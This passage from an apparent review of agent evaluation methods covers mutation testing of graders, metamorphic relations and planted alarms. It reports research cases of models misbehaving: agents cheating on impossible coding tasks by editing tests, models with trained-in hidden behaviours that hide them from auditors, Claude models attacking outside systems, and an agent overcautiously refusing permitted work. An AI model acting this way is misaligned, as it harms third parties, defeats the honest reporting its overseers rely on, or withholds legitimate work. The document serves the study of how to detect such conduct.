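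| Test suite | Coordination (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Task success | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Reference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reference suite's perfect score follows from the definition of a killable mutant. A mutant counts as killable only if a test of an obligation connected to the changed element kills it, and the reference suite contains all of those tests, so any mutant it missed dropped out of the calculation. Under the coordination criterion, 101 of the 1,084 mutants dropped out, and some of them may be real faults that none of the four suites could detect.

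The three smaller suites killed between 40% and 56% of the safety mutants. All four suites used the same criterion, so the differences in their scores come mostly from what the tests led the agents to do. A suite with no request that tempts an agent toward a forbidden tool finds the fault only if an agent makes the forbidden call unprompted. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if agents never did so, these suites would score zero.

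Seeing the effect of recognition requires comparing two criteria on the same runs. The researchers made 80 mutants in which a tool returns errors or malformed data. Of these, 45 were killable under the coordination criterion and 62 under the outcome criterion. When the FAQ agent's lookup tool fails, the agent still calls it, so the list of tools and handoffs can look normal. But the agent can no longer answer the customer, which only the outcome criterion detects.

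Even the low safety scores may overstate how well ordinary evaluations detect safety faults. The task-success suite killed half of the safety mutants using a criterion that covered every forbidden call. If the same tests had checked only whether the customer received an answer, they would probably have caught far fewer, since an agent can use a forbidden tool and still answer correctly.

The paper reports that deleting a restriction was the hardest fault to detect, with the smaller suites killing only 19% to 28% of those mutants under the outcome criterion. This striking result calls for caution because the paper describes the fault inconsistently. According to the introduction, the deletion silently allows the forbidden call, but according to the method description, the tool remains uncallable because the operator doesn't add a permission. The second account fits the finding that none of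 these mutants was killable under the safety criterion. If that account is right, the suites mostly missed a change that let no forbidden call through, which is much less worrying than the introduction suggests.

### Faults that disappear in an average

Developers often change an agent's policy or tools and then rerun an evaluation to see whether anything broke. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, tested whether they would notice. He planted seven faults in an airline agent from τ²-bench:

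- He deleted the policy's 24-hour cancellation rule.
- He reversed another condition in the policy.
- He removed the tool for canceling reservations.
- He renamed a parameter of a tool.
- He told the agent to transfer every customer to a human.
- He cut the policy to its first 40%.
- He cut the conversation history to the last four turns.

One test suite was the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks. A language model generated another from the policy and the tool descriptions. It extracted 30 requirements and wrote an ordinary scenario, an edge case and a difficult but legitimate request for each, for a total of 90 scenarios. A suite counted as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the drop excluded zero.

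The generated suite detected one of the seven faults, the agent that transfers everyone, and the hand-written suite detected none. That detection depended on the threshold, since the pass rate fell by 14 points and a threshold of 15 would have missed it.

The main reason is arithmetic. If a fault affects only some scenarios, and *b* of them passed before the change, the fault can lower the pass rate of a suite of *N* scenarios by at most:

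maximum drop = b ÷ N

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involve the cancellation tool, and the original agent passed three of them. Removing the tool can therefore lower the pass rate by at most three tasks in 50, or six points, which is below the threshold. All three tasks failed once the tool was gone, but the agent happened to do better on other tasks, so the total rose from 25 passes to 27. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have seen a small improvement, even though the agent could no longer handle cancellations.

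In this case the tests reached the fault and the grader failed the affected runs, but the overall average hid the failures. Yadav found that four of the five faults whose affected scenarios he could identify in advance could not lower the average by more than the threshold. Developers can calculate the maximum drop before planting a fault, and they can score the affected scenarios separately. On the seven cancellation tasks alone, the pass rate fell by 43 points, but that figure is unstable. When Yadav ran the seven tasks three more times each, the original agent passed only three of 21 runs and the faulty agent passed none, a drop of 14 points.

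Planted changes don't always make an agent worse. Deleting the 24-hour rule raised the agent's pass rate by 31 points on the 13 hand-written tasks connected with it. The original agent had applied the rule too broadly and refused requests it should have granted.

The agent that transfers everyone shows that checks can differ in how well they recognize a fault. Transfers rose from 36% to 84% of conversations in the hand-written airline tasks. Many tasks should end with the database unchanged, which an agent can achieve by doing nothing, so a check of the final state can't distinguish a needless transfer from a justified refusal. On the generated scenarios, the pass rate by the program's check fell by only seven points in the airline domain and not at all in retail. The pass rate fell by 22 points in airline and 20 in retail when a language model read the conversations and judged them.

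These two graders often disagreed. Both judged 488 airline conversations, and they gave the same verdict on 75% of them. That sounds respectable, but both passed most runs, and two graders who pass most runs will often agree by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here κ was 0.21, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 68% of the conversations. In retail, κ was only 0.09.

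The disagreement doesn't show which grader was right. Of the 488 conversations, about 16% passed the program's check but failed the model's, and about 10% did the reverse. The same model also played the agent and the customer, so when grading it may have missed the same things it missed as the agent. But it was stricter than the program mainly on one fault, where the agent transferred everyone. Among conversations that passed the program's check, the model failed 26% with that fault and 13% with the unmodified agent. That increase would give a developer good reason to read those conversations.

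### Planting faults in the grader

A grader is software too, and someone can plant faults in it and see whether anything notices. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, an audit of τ-bench from October 2026, does this with eight checks. Five of them are invariants, conditions that a grader must satisfy whatever the task:

- Calling the grader doesn't change the state it grades.
- Calling it twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state.
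- The order in which it scores runs doesn't affect the verdicts.
- If it crashes halfway, it restores the state and reports the error.
- After a run ends, the environment still holds what the agent left there.

The other three are known-answer controls, which give the grader a run whose correct verdict is known. The grader must fail a run that accomplishes nothing and a run in which the agent says the right words but doesn't make the required changes. It must pass the reference solution and a reply that uses an accepted alternative spelling.

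The auditor planted seven classes of defect, including a grader that passes everything, one that ignores the database, and one that resets the database without restoring it. Each class had several variants, 21 in all, and the auditor tried every variant on the benchmark's retail and airline domains and on a small artificial one, for a total of 63 combinations. In 57 of these combinations, separate probes could show that the faulty grader behaved differently from the correct one. The eight checks detected 54 of the 57 and raised no false alarm on the correct grader.

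All three misses involved the same variant, a grader that suppresses its internal error. The check for crashes can test what happens after an error only if the error is visible. Since the grader suppressed it, the check recorded the case as "not applicable." A summary by class would have hidden this gap, because the checks caught at least one variant of every class.

The auditor also wrote all the variants, so 54 of 57 doesn't estimate how many unknown defects the checks would find. But the results show which checks are hard to replace. Only the control with a run that accomplishes nothing caught the graders that pass everything or ignore the database. That control is also one of the easiest checks to add to an evaluation.

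A real defect prompted the audit. To compute the correct final state, τ-bench's grading function resets the database, replays the reference solution and leaves the result in place. Its verdict is correct because it records the agent's final state before the reset. The benchmark's own runner uses that verdict and never reads the database again, so its scores are unaffected. The auditor's harness, a separate program for running the evaluation, scored each run after the session had ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so the harness compared that solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye would pass the database check.

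This went unnoticed across 4,320 runs. The auditor couldn't repeat them, but the records contained every tool call, so the auditor replayed the calls on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results exactly. Passes on the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

The error also distorted the comparison between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, 98.0%, but lost about 34 points in the correction and dropped to third place. Qwen3.7-Plus lost about 25 points and moved into first, though its lead over the agent now in second was too small to be conclusive.

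The same approach would work for misbehavior. An evaluator could script a run where the refund agent skips the eligibility check, or where a model in a cyber exercise contacts a harmless machine outside the permitted list, and confirm that the grader flags it. Evaluators can also plant faults in stored run records to test a model that acts as judge. Some benchmarks make such audits difficult. The auditor tried to apply the eight checks to a second benchmark but couldn't, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state.

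### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults may differ from real ones, because testers choose them for being easy to make. Just and colleagues tested this on 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. If that test also killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the real fault as coupled to a mutant.

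By this standard, 73% of the real faults were coupled. Another 32 faults, about 9%, would have needed stronger or additional mutation operators. The remaining 63 had no suitable operator. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. In another case, a program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. With some large numbers, the product overflows to zero even though neither number is zero. A tool that makes small, general changes is unlikely to produce that mistake.

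Just and colleagues also found that mutation scores predicted the detection of real faults better than statement coverage did. Papadakis and colleagues objected that, as with coverage, the size of the test sets could account for much of the correlation between mutation scores and fault detection. When they compared sets of equal size, the correlation fell from 0.35–0.75 to 0.05–0.20. Yet the 10% of sets with the highest mutation scores still caught real faults more often than random sets of the same size. Where this difference was statistically significant, it averaged 11 percentage points in Java programs and 46 in C programs.

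Chen and colleagues object to holding size fixed, for the same reasons they give when discussing coverage. Whether or not they are right, most mutants provide little information about any particular real fault. Papadakis and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the fault they were studying. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults*, which uses a stricter scale based on which tests fail and why, classified about 10% of 32,002 mutants as strongly coupled to real faults.

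If two graders judge the same runs with the same planted faults, the number of tests can't explain why one catches more. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* makes this argument for its own experiments, which change the oracle but keep the tests and mutants the same. The graders may still rank differently on real faults.

For agents, the assumption about competent programmers is the weakest part of the method. It may hold for a workflow's permissions, which a person typed, but no programmer wrote a model's tendency to cut corners, and there is no reason to expect a misbehaving model to differ from a well-behaved one by a single small edit. For instance, none of the fourteen workflow operators would produce Claude Mythos 5's decision to publish a malicious package.

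A missed fault supports a firmer conclusion about the grader than a caught one does. A grader that passes a scripted refund with no eligibility check will also pass a live agent's run that leaves the same evidence. But a grader that flags the scripted refund might still miss a live agent's violation that leaves less obvious evidence.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can come closer to real misbehavior by changing the model itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to these behaviors when asked directly. An AI investigator then uses various tools to try to discover each model's hidden behavior.

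These models serve as mutants for testing a whole audit. To kill one, the investigator has to find a situation that brings out the behavior and then recognize it as a problem. If the investigator fails, its conversation records can show whether the behavior never appeared or appeared and was overlooked. The most effective tools used additional models to write many different prompts for the suspect model. This suggests that bringing out the behavior was a large part of the difficulty, though varied prompts may also make a behavior easier to recognize by showing it several times.

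Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behavior. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made the audits harder still. A developer who tested an audit only on the easier models would overestimate how well it works. Nobody knows which kind of training, if any, produces behavior similar to a tendency a model acquires by accident.

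An audit also needs models without an implanted behavior. Otherwise, an investigator that reported a secret loyalty in every model would find every implanted one, and its score would not measure how often it raises false alarms.

Anthropic might have found the gap in its pre-release audits by running them on mutants, models deliberately trained to misbehave. The audits included no exercise in which a model might mistake a real system for a simulated one, so a version of Claude trained to attack any machine within reach during a cyber exercise could well have passed them. But someone at Anthropic would first have had to think of that behavior, and they could then have added the missing exercise directly.

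## Checking relations between runs

Someone has to think of a fault before planting it, and most graders need a rule or a reference answer to judge whether a run was acceptable. Metamorphic testing requires less prior knowledge. A tester runs a system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The tester can often do this without knowing the right output for any of the inputs. For example, two customers with identical orders should get the same refund. If one gets $60 and the other $40, at least one payment is wrong, and a tester can see this without reading the refund policy.

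### How the method works

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method as a way to learn more from tests that a program passes. Testers usually set these tests aside, but each one can suggest others. One example is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in position 6. The tester then looks up the two neighbors, 18 and 40, which must be in positions 5 and 7. The program reports that neither is in the list, because a fault makes it skip an item whenever it moves to the upper half.

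Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication. If *f* is the program and there are at least two inputs, then:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the output relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. The tester changes a source input into a follow-up input so that the two satisfy Rᵢ, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy Rₒ.

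The standard example is a program that computes sines. In *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016) ask whether −0.5365 is correct for the sine of 12. Few people could say, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every *x*, so the follow-up input is π − 12, or about −8.8584. The program passes if it returns −0.5365 again, but if it returns −0.4911, at least one of the two results is wrong.

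The outputs don't have to be equal. Adding a word to a search query should not increase the number of results:

Count(q) ≥ Count(q + k)

In an example from Segura and colleagues, Google reported about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". This satisfies the relation that adding a word to a query should not increase the number of results. A higher count for the longer query would have revealed a fault, even though nobody knows how many pages really match either query.

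A rule such as "check eligibility before refunding" can be checked on a single run, but checking a metamorphic relation requires comparing runs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describe a relation as a necessary condition for correctness, so it is only a partial oracle. A program that returned 0 for every sine would pass the test above even though it is wrong.

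### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues studied how well the method works on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 191 relations for language tasks in 44 of them, and implemented 36. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using tasks such as answering questions about a text and judging whether a review is positive. The models violated the relation in 18% of tests on average, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

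In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether a statement followed from a description. It first answered that the statement neither followed from the description nor contradicted it, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement did follow. The relation shows that the two answers conflict, but Cho and colleagues had to read the text to determine that the first was right.

The data also included correct answers to the original questions, so the researchers could compare the two methods. The table shows the approximate share of all tests in each category.

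| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs satisfy the relation | 53% | 27% |
| Outputs violate the relation | 11% | 10% |

Checking only the labeled answers would have passed the 11% in the lower left cell, where the problem is probably in the answer to the changed question. But the relations missed more problems than they caught that the labels did not. They flagged little more than a quarter of the tests with a wrong original answer, because a model that gets a question wrong often makes a similar mistake on the reworded version.

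The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real errors. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the question too much or too little. For instance, a program that introduced misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. In other cases, the test compared the answers incorrectly, such as when it treated "son" and "successor" as inconsistent, although both can describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that the program that measures the similarity of two answers effectively becomes part of the oracle.

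The 11% therefore includes false alarms. If 38% of those violations were false alarms too, then in about 7% of tests the relations would have revealed real errors that the labels missed. This estimate is rough because the hand-checked sample gave equal weight to every combination of model, task and relation.

### From answers to actions

Two replies from an agent can differ in wording even when the agent did the same thing. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, therefore compares the final states that the agent leaves behind. An action metamorphic relation is a pair (φ, ψ), in which φ changes the task description and ψ specifies how the final states should be related. In most cases, the agent should reach the goal under both descriptions or neither:

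v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

Here S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the final states for the original and the changed description, and *v* is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, a request for a meeting "tomorrow" should lead to the same booking as a request that gives tomorrow's date, though the agent may take different steps to make the booking.

Gupta tested this on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. With the original task descriptions, agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.9%). When the descriptions contained changes such as paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through, they succeeded in 141 of 160 (88.1%). Each agent had only two runs per version of a task under the same conditions, and half of the runs included simulated tool failures, so results for individual tasks are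 uncertain.

These relations would not catch a refund agent that skips the eligibility check under both descriptions, because *v* grades only the end state. Every task in the benchmark also has a known goal, so the relations mainly extend the tests to new wordings. Someone looking for misbehavior would also have to compare what happened earlier in the runs, such as the tool calls before each payment.

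de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested whether seven models gave equivalent solutions when a problem changed in form but not in meaning. The 19 problems came from fields such as physics and economics and involved no tools. The researchers reworded them, reordered the facts, or placed them in a business setting, among other changes. They scored each solution by how similar its text was to a reference solution, and counted it as stable if the change moved this score by less than 0.05.

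By this measure, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, at 79.6%, while Hermes-4-70B was stable only 50.7% of the time. But Hermes's solutions were closer to the reference on average, scoring 0.667 against Qwen's 0.514, so anyone choosing between the two on stability alone would have picked the one with the lower score.

### Relations about harm

When evaluators are concerned with misbehavior, they can compare how often an agent commits a particular act before and after a change to its situation. In the table below, *p* is the probability of the act before the change and *p′* is the probability after it. The last column is for an agent that commits the act in every run.

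| Change | What should happen | Would the agent pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request without changing its meaning | Forbidden acts remain equally frequent (p′ = p) | Yes |
| Give an instruction a few turns earlier | The agent breaks it no more often (p′ ≤ p) | Yes |
| Make the task longer or the tools less reliable | The agent breaks rules no more often (p′ ≤ p) | Yes |
| Withdraw permission to use a tool | The agent uses the tool no more often (p′ ≤ p) | Yes |
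| Withdraw permission to use a tool the agent has been using | The agent uses it less often (p′ < p) | No |
| Add evidence that an attack would hurt a third party | The agent attacks less often (p′ < p) | No |

Researchers have tested several of these relations, often without calling them metamorphic. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) takes 370 harmful requests and adds four reworded versions of each, making 1,850 prompts. Safety-trained models tend to refuse or distort such requests when asked to reword them, so the researchers prepared the versions in advance, where possible with methods that have no safety filter. Moshood and colleagues also mention LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual benchmark with seven metamorphic relations for safety behavior. Prompts like these test what a model will write, but an agent can also cause harm through its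 tools.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) concerns the relation about longer tasks and unreliable tools, both of which reduced the share of constraints that agents satisfied, although nobody was trying to mislead them. The agents could produce travel plans that looked feasible but didn't meet the user's explicit requirements. A bad itinerary is a fairly mild failure, but dropping a safeguard when a tool stops working could be much more serious.

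*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of permission. It uses families of four tasks with the same tools and a similar workflow. The tasks in a family differ in whether they look routine or risky and whether the agent has permission to carry them out. The agent should behave differently when only the permission changes, but not when only the appearance does.

GPT-5.5 behaved safely in 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but were forbidden. This score alone doesn't show good judgment about permission, because an agent that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of the tasks that looked risky but were allowed. An uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of those, but behaved safely in only 66.4% of the forbidden ones.

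These two kinds of task differ in both appearance and permission, so comparing them can't show whether an agent responded to the appearance or the permission. The results within families do suggest excessive caution. In 16 of the 17 systems tested, the most common failure was to handle the forbidden task safely but not complete the permitted one.

### Editing the evidence in real incidents

When Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents, it cut off an incident's record at a chosen point, edited the evidence the model had seen, and let the model continue from there many times. A language model then graded whether each continuation included the harmful action. Anthropic ran these resampling experiments to find out what had caused the behavior, but they can also be interpreted as metamorphic tests. The original record is the source input, the edited record is the follow-up, and the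 relation concerns how often the attack continues.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The table shows how often the model engaged with the company's system again after different edits.

| Edit to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
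| A domain registration showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A forceful note to the model that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The domain registration had almost no effect. Anthropic had expected this, because the model already described the website as real in its reasoning. The registration added little information, so this is a weak test of whether evidence of harm reduces attacks. The banner and the note test the relation about permission, and the model satisfied it. But its response to an explicit ban doesn't make its behavior acceptable when there is no ban. Nobody had authorized the attack in the unedited record either, and the model still engaged with the system in 69% of continuations.

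The result for Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying. The investigators restarted it just before it committed to publishing a malicious software package, and added signs that the systems around it were real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations with or without the added evidence, which violates the relation that evidence of harm should reduce attacks. A grader that read only the model's reasoning would have seen a strong response to the evidence and missed the violation.

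A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. The investigators added one line stating that a host was on the public internet and was neither an emulated service nor a replica. The model then never tried to upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. Evaluators who had tried only this unambiguous line would have recorded a pass, even though the same relation failed when the evidence was merely suggestive.

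The timing of an instruction also mattered. Investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. The instruction was just as valid three turns later, so the drop violates the relation about giving an instruction earlier. A test that placed the reminder right before the dangerous step would make the model look much more obedient than it is over a long run.

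Investigators also inserted statements into the reasoning of Anthropic's internal research model. The model always backed off after a statement that the situation was real, and never after a statement that the internet was simulated. It backed off 5.5% of the time without an edit and 14% of the time after a neutral statement, which suggests that inserting text can have some effect whatever it says. Using a neutral statement as a control helps evaluators separate the effect of what a statement says from the effect of inserting it.

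Anthropic warns that edited records and simulated tool results may lead to unrepresentative behavior. The models also continued from records that already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged more of them. Of its automatically graded results, Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, because these depend less on whether a grader is too strict or too lenient overall. Metamorphic relations in general have this advantage, but they can lose it if the edit also influences the grader. For example, a certificate that makes a system look real might also make the grader more likely to classify the same command as an attack.

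### Agents that are consistently wrong

A refund agent that never checks eligibility satisfies every relation that requires its behavior to stay the same between runs. It skips the check whether the customer is polite or angry and whether the request is short or long, so comparing those runs reveals no violation. Relations that only forbid an increase in misbehavior also fail to detect the problem, because an agent that already misbehaves in every run can't do so more often.

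Only the last two relations in the catalog would catch an agent that always commits the act, because they require a decrease. They should apply only if the agent committed the act at least sometimes to begin with. Otherwise, an agent that never attacks anyone would fail for not attacking less. They are also easy to satisfy. An agent that attacks in every run without the evidence and in 90% of runs with it would pass, but it is still dangerous. Evaluators could also require the rate to fall below 5%, but that is an ordinary criterion, which somebody has to justify separately.

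Comparing how often an act occurs also requires a way to recognize it in each run. If a grader can already recognize forbidden acts, it can flag them directly, and comparing runs only adds information about what influences those acts. Relations are more useful as oracles for things that are easy to observe but hard to judge. An evaluator may not know what refund a customer is owed, but can compare the amounts two customers received.

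The same approach could have helped in the cybersecurity exercises. Even without a list of the machines that belonged to an exercise, the evaluators could have counted connections to a particular server while varying the evidence about who owned it. If the count stayed the same whether the server appeared to belong to the exercise or to an unrelated business, they would have had reason to investigate. But somebody would still have had to realize that ownership mattered.

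A violation also doesn't show which run was wrong. If an agent grants a refund to a customer who writes politely but refuses the same refund when she writes angrily, either decision may be the mistake. Until someone reads the policy to find out which, evaluators shouldn't count the violation as evidence that the agent is too generous or too strict.

### Telling a violation from chance

An agent can also behave differently when nothing has changed. If it commits an act in 45% of runs, two runs on identical input will differ about half the time (2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495). A single pair of runs is therefore very weak evidence of whether the agent violates a relation. Zheng and colleagues note that differences in software and hardware can make a model's output vary even when the model is set to always select the most probable next word.

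One way to measure this variation is to include an unchanged version, as de Zarzà and colleagues did. Another is to repeat the tests that failed. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind 99,099 violations nine more times each. Counting the original run, 62% of the violations occurred in at least six of the ten runs, but only 28% in all ten.

For agents, evaluators can run each version many times and compare the rates with a statistical test. The percentages for Opus 4.7 would fit 48 continuations per version, with the model engaging with the company's system in 33 continuations of the unedited version, 32 of the version with the registration record and 11 of the version with the banner. If those counts are right and the continuations were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 33 and 11 in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

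The difference between 33 and 32 is harder to interpret. It is compatible with no effect, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 21 percentage points to a rise of 17. The registration record might have had a considerable effect that 48 continuations were too few to reveal. Evaluators who want to show that a change makes no difference should first decide how large a difference would matter, then run enough tests to rule out a difference that large.

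Comparing versions takes many more runs when misbehavior is rare. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a fall in the misbehavior rate from 45% to 25% takes about 85 runs of each version, while detecting a fall from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140. Restarting a recorded run just before the harmful step, as Anthropic did, reduces the number of runs needed because the agent misbehaves more often from that point. The result then applies to an agent that is already close to doing harm, and is weaker evidence of how often an agent gets that far.

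## Tasks and alarms that make misbehavior visible

Comparing runs works best when the behavior being compared is easy to observe, and an agent's misbehavior often isn't. Evaluators can sometimes change the environment or the task so that a wrong act produces an unmistakable signal. Software testers have done this for memory errors, a large class of faults, by making programs crash as soon as one occurs.

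### Turning silent errors into crashes

Crashes are the standard implicit oracle, and fuzzing, which tests a program with random inputs, relies on them. Barr and colleagues explain that "don't crash" applies to nearly all inputs, while a rule like "a late payment costs 10" applies to only some.

Many faults never cause a crash, though. Suppose a program reserves memory for 100 characters and writes a 101st. As *IdSan* (2020) explains, such an error often just overwrites another variable. The program continues with a wrong value, and a test passes unless it checks something that depends on that value.

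A sanitizer is a tool that observes a program while it runs and, as Song, Lettner and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2018), can catch incorrect behavior as it happens. Google released one called AddressSanitizer in 2011. According to Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, it works roughly like this:

1. When the program requests a block of memory, the tool reserves extra bytes on both sides of the block and marks them as forbidden.
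2. When the program releases the block, the tool marks all of it as forbidden and delays its reuse.
3. Before the program reads or writes memory, added code checks whether the address is forbidden. If it is, the tool reports the error and stops the program.

To make the check fast, the tool keeps one status byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory and finds it with simple arithmetic:

status address = (memory address ÷ 8, rounded down) + a fixed offset

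A status of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes. A status from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the start, and a negative status means it may use none.

In ten months, AddressSanitizer found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome. The two main sources of these reports were fuzzing and regular runs of the existing unit tests. Some of those tests had presumably been triggering the faults and still passing. In RIPR terms, a test still has to reach the faulty code and cause an error, but with AddressSanitizer the error propagates to a crash, so the test fails whatever its assertions check.

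The tool slows programs down by 73% on average, much less than the older tool Valgrind. Valgrind had helped find hundreds of significant bugs in Chromium, but it made the tests at least ten times slower, according to *Testing Chromium* (Serebryany, 2011).

AddressSanitizer can still miss memory errors. If a program writes to position 500 of a 100-character block, the write may skip over the forbidden bytes and land in another valid block. The tool also can't detect a wrong value written to a valid location, such as a late fee of 100 instead of 10.

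### Alarms around an agent

Evaluators can build similar alarms by planting things that no honest run would touch. At the refund desk, they could add a file of fake card numbers that no task needs, or an administrator account that no task requires. In a cybersecurity exercise, they could turn the rule against contacting outside machines into a live alert. These alarms help with different conditions for catching misbehavior:

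| Alarm | Does it create an opportunity to misbehave? | Where is the evidence? | What counts as a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted file | Yes | The log of file access | Reading the file |
| Unused account | Yes, if the agent can find the password | The login log | Any attempt to log in |
| Network alert | No | The network's own log | Contact with any address that isn't on the list |

All three provide evidence and a criterion, but only the planted file and the account also help with reach. None of them makes the agent misbehave, so if an alarm doesn't go off, it may only be because the agent wasn't tempted.

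Since its incidents, Anthropic has built an alarm of the third kind. It looks for unexpected internet access and for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a sanitizer, it acts at the moment of the error, before the effects can spread.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most extensive results for planted data. Each task sets an expectation of honest work, plants a clue to a shortcut and defines which act counts as cheating. In one task, the agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to a file of coordinates outside the working directory. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the file is cheating. Across ten categories of task, overall scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude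 Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

The planted file also makes misconduct easier to recognize when an agent says one thing and does another. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 found the location of a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy the work, then opened the file in its next call. A grader told that the file is off limits can flag this as misconduct regardless of what the agent wrote.

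Such an alarm is reliable only to the extent that honest work doesn't trigger it. An agent that searches every file for a keyword might open a planted file by accident. Phan and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing ordinary exploration, such as listing file names. An agent can also steal real customer data without touching the fake card numbers, much as a faulty program can skip over the forbidden bytes and write beyond them.

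Planted data can mislead an agent as well as tempt it. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) has 41 office tasks, some of which contain a planted false record, such as a misleading comment on a support ticket. In 2,337 runs, 19 models followed planted records 266 times. These agents may have believed what they read, so the alarm shows that an agent followed a planted record but not why it did.

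### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Evaluators can also design a task so that success is itself evidence of misconduct. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) did this in *ImpossibleBench* with coding tasks, which consist of a written description and tests that the finished code should pass. They used a language model to change the tests to contradict the description. In the one-off version, a single test requires the wrong result, such as 3 when the description implies 2. In the conflicting version, two tests require different results for the same input.

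The agent has instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests are flawed. It cannot pass honestly under these instructions, so the benchmark counts every pass as cheating. This lets a grader that checks only the end state catch misconduct along the way, which such graders normally miss.

Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected the tests' inputs and returned the expected answers. In one case, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

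GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairs to real software projects, and in 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated in only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Its cheating rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks was 92% with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest. Letting it flag a flawed task and quit reduced its rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%.

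Newer models still cheat on these tasks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks:

| Model | Cheated on one-off tasks | Cheated on all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |

None of the three passed a conflicting task, but they may still have tried to cheat. The benchmark counts only passes, so an agent that edits the tests, fails anyway and gives up gets the same score as an honest one.

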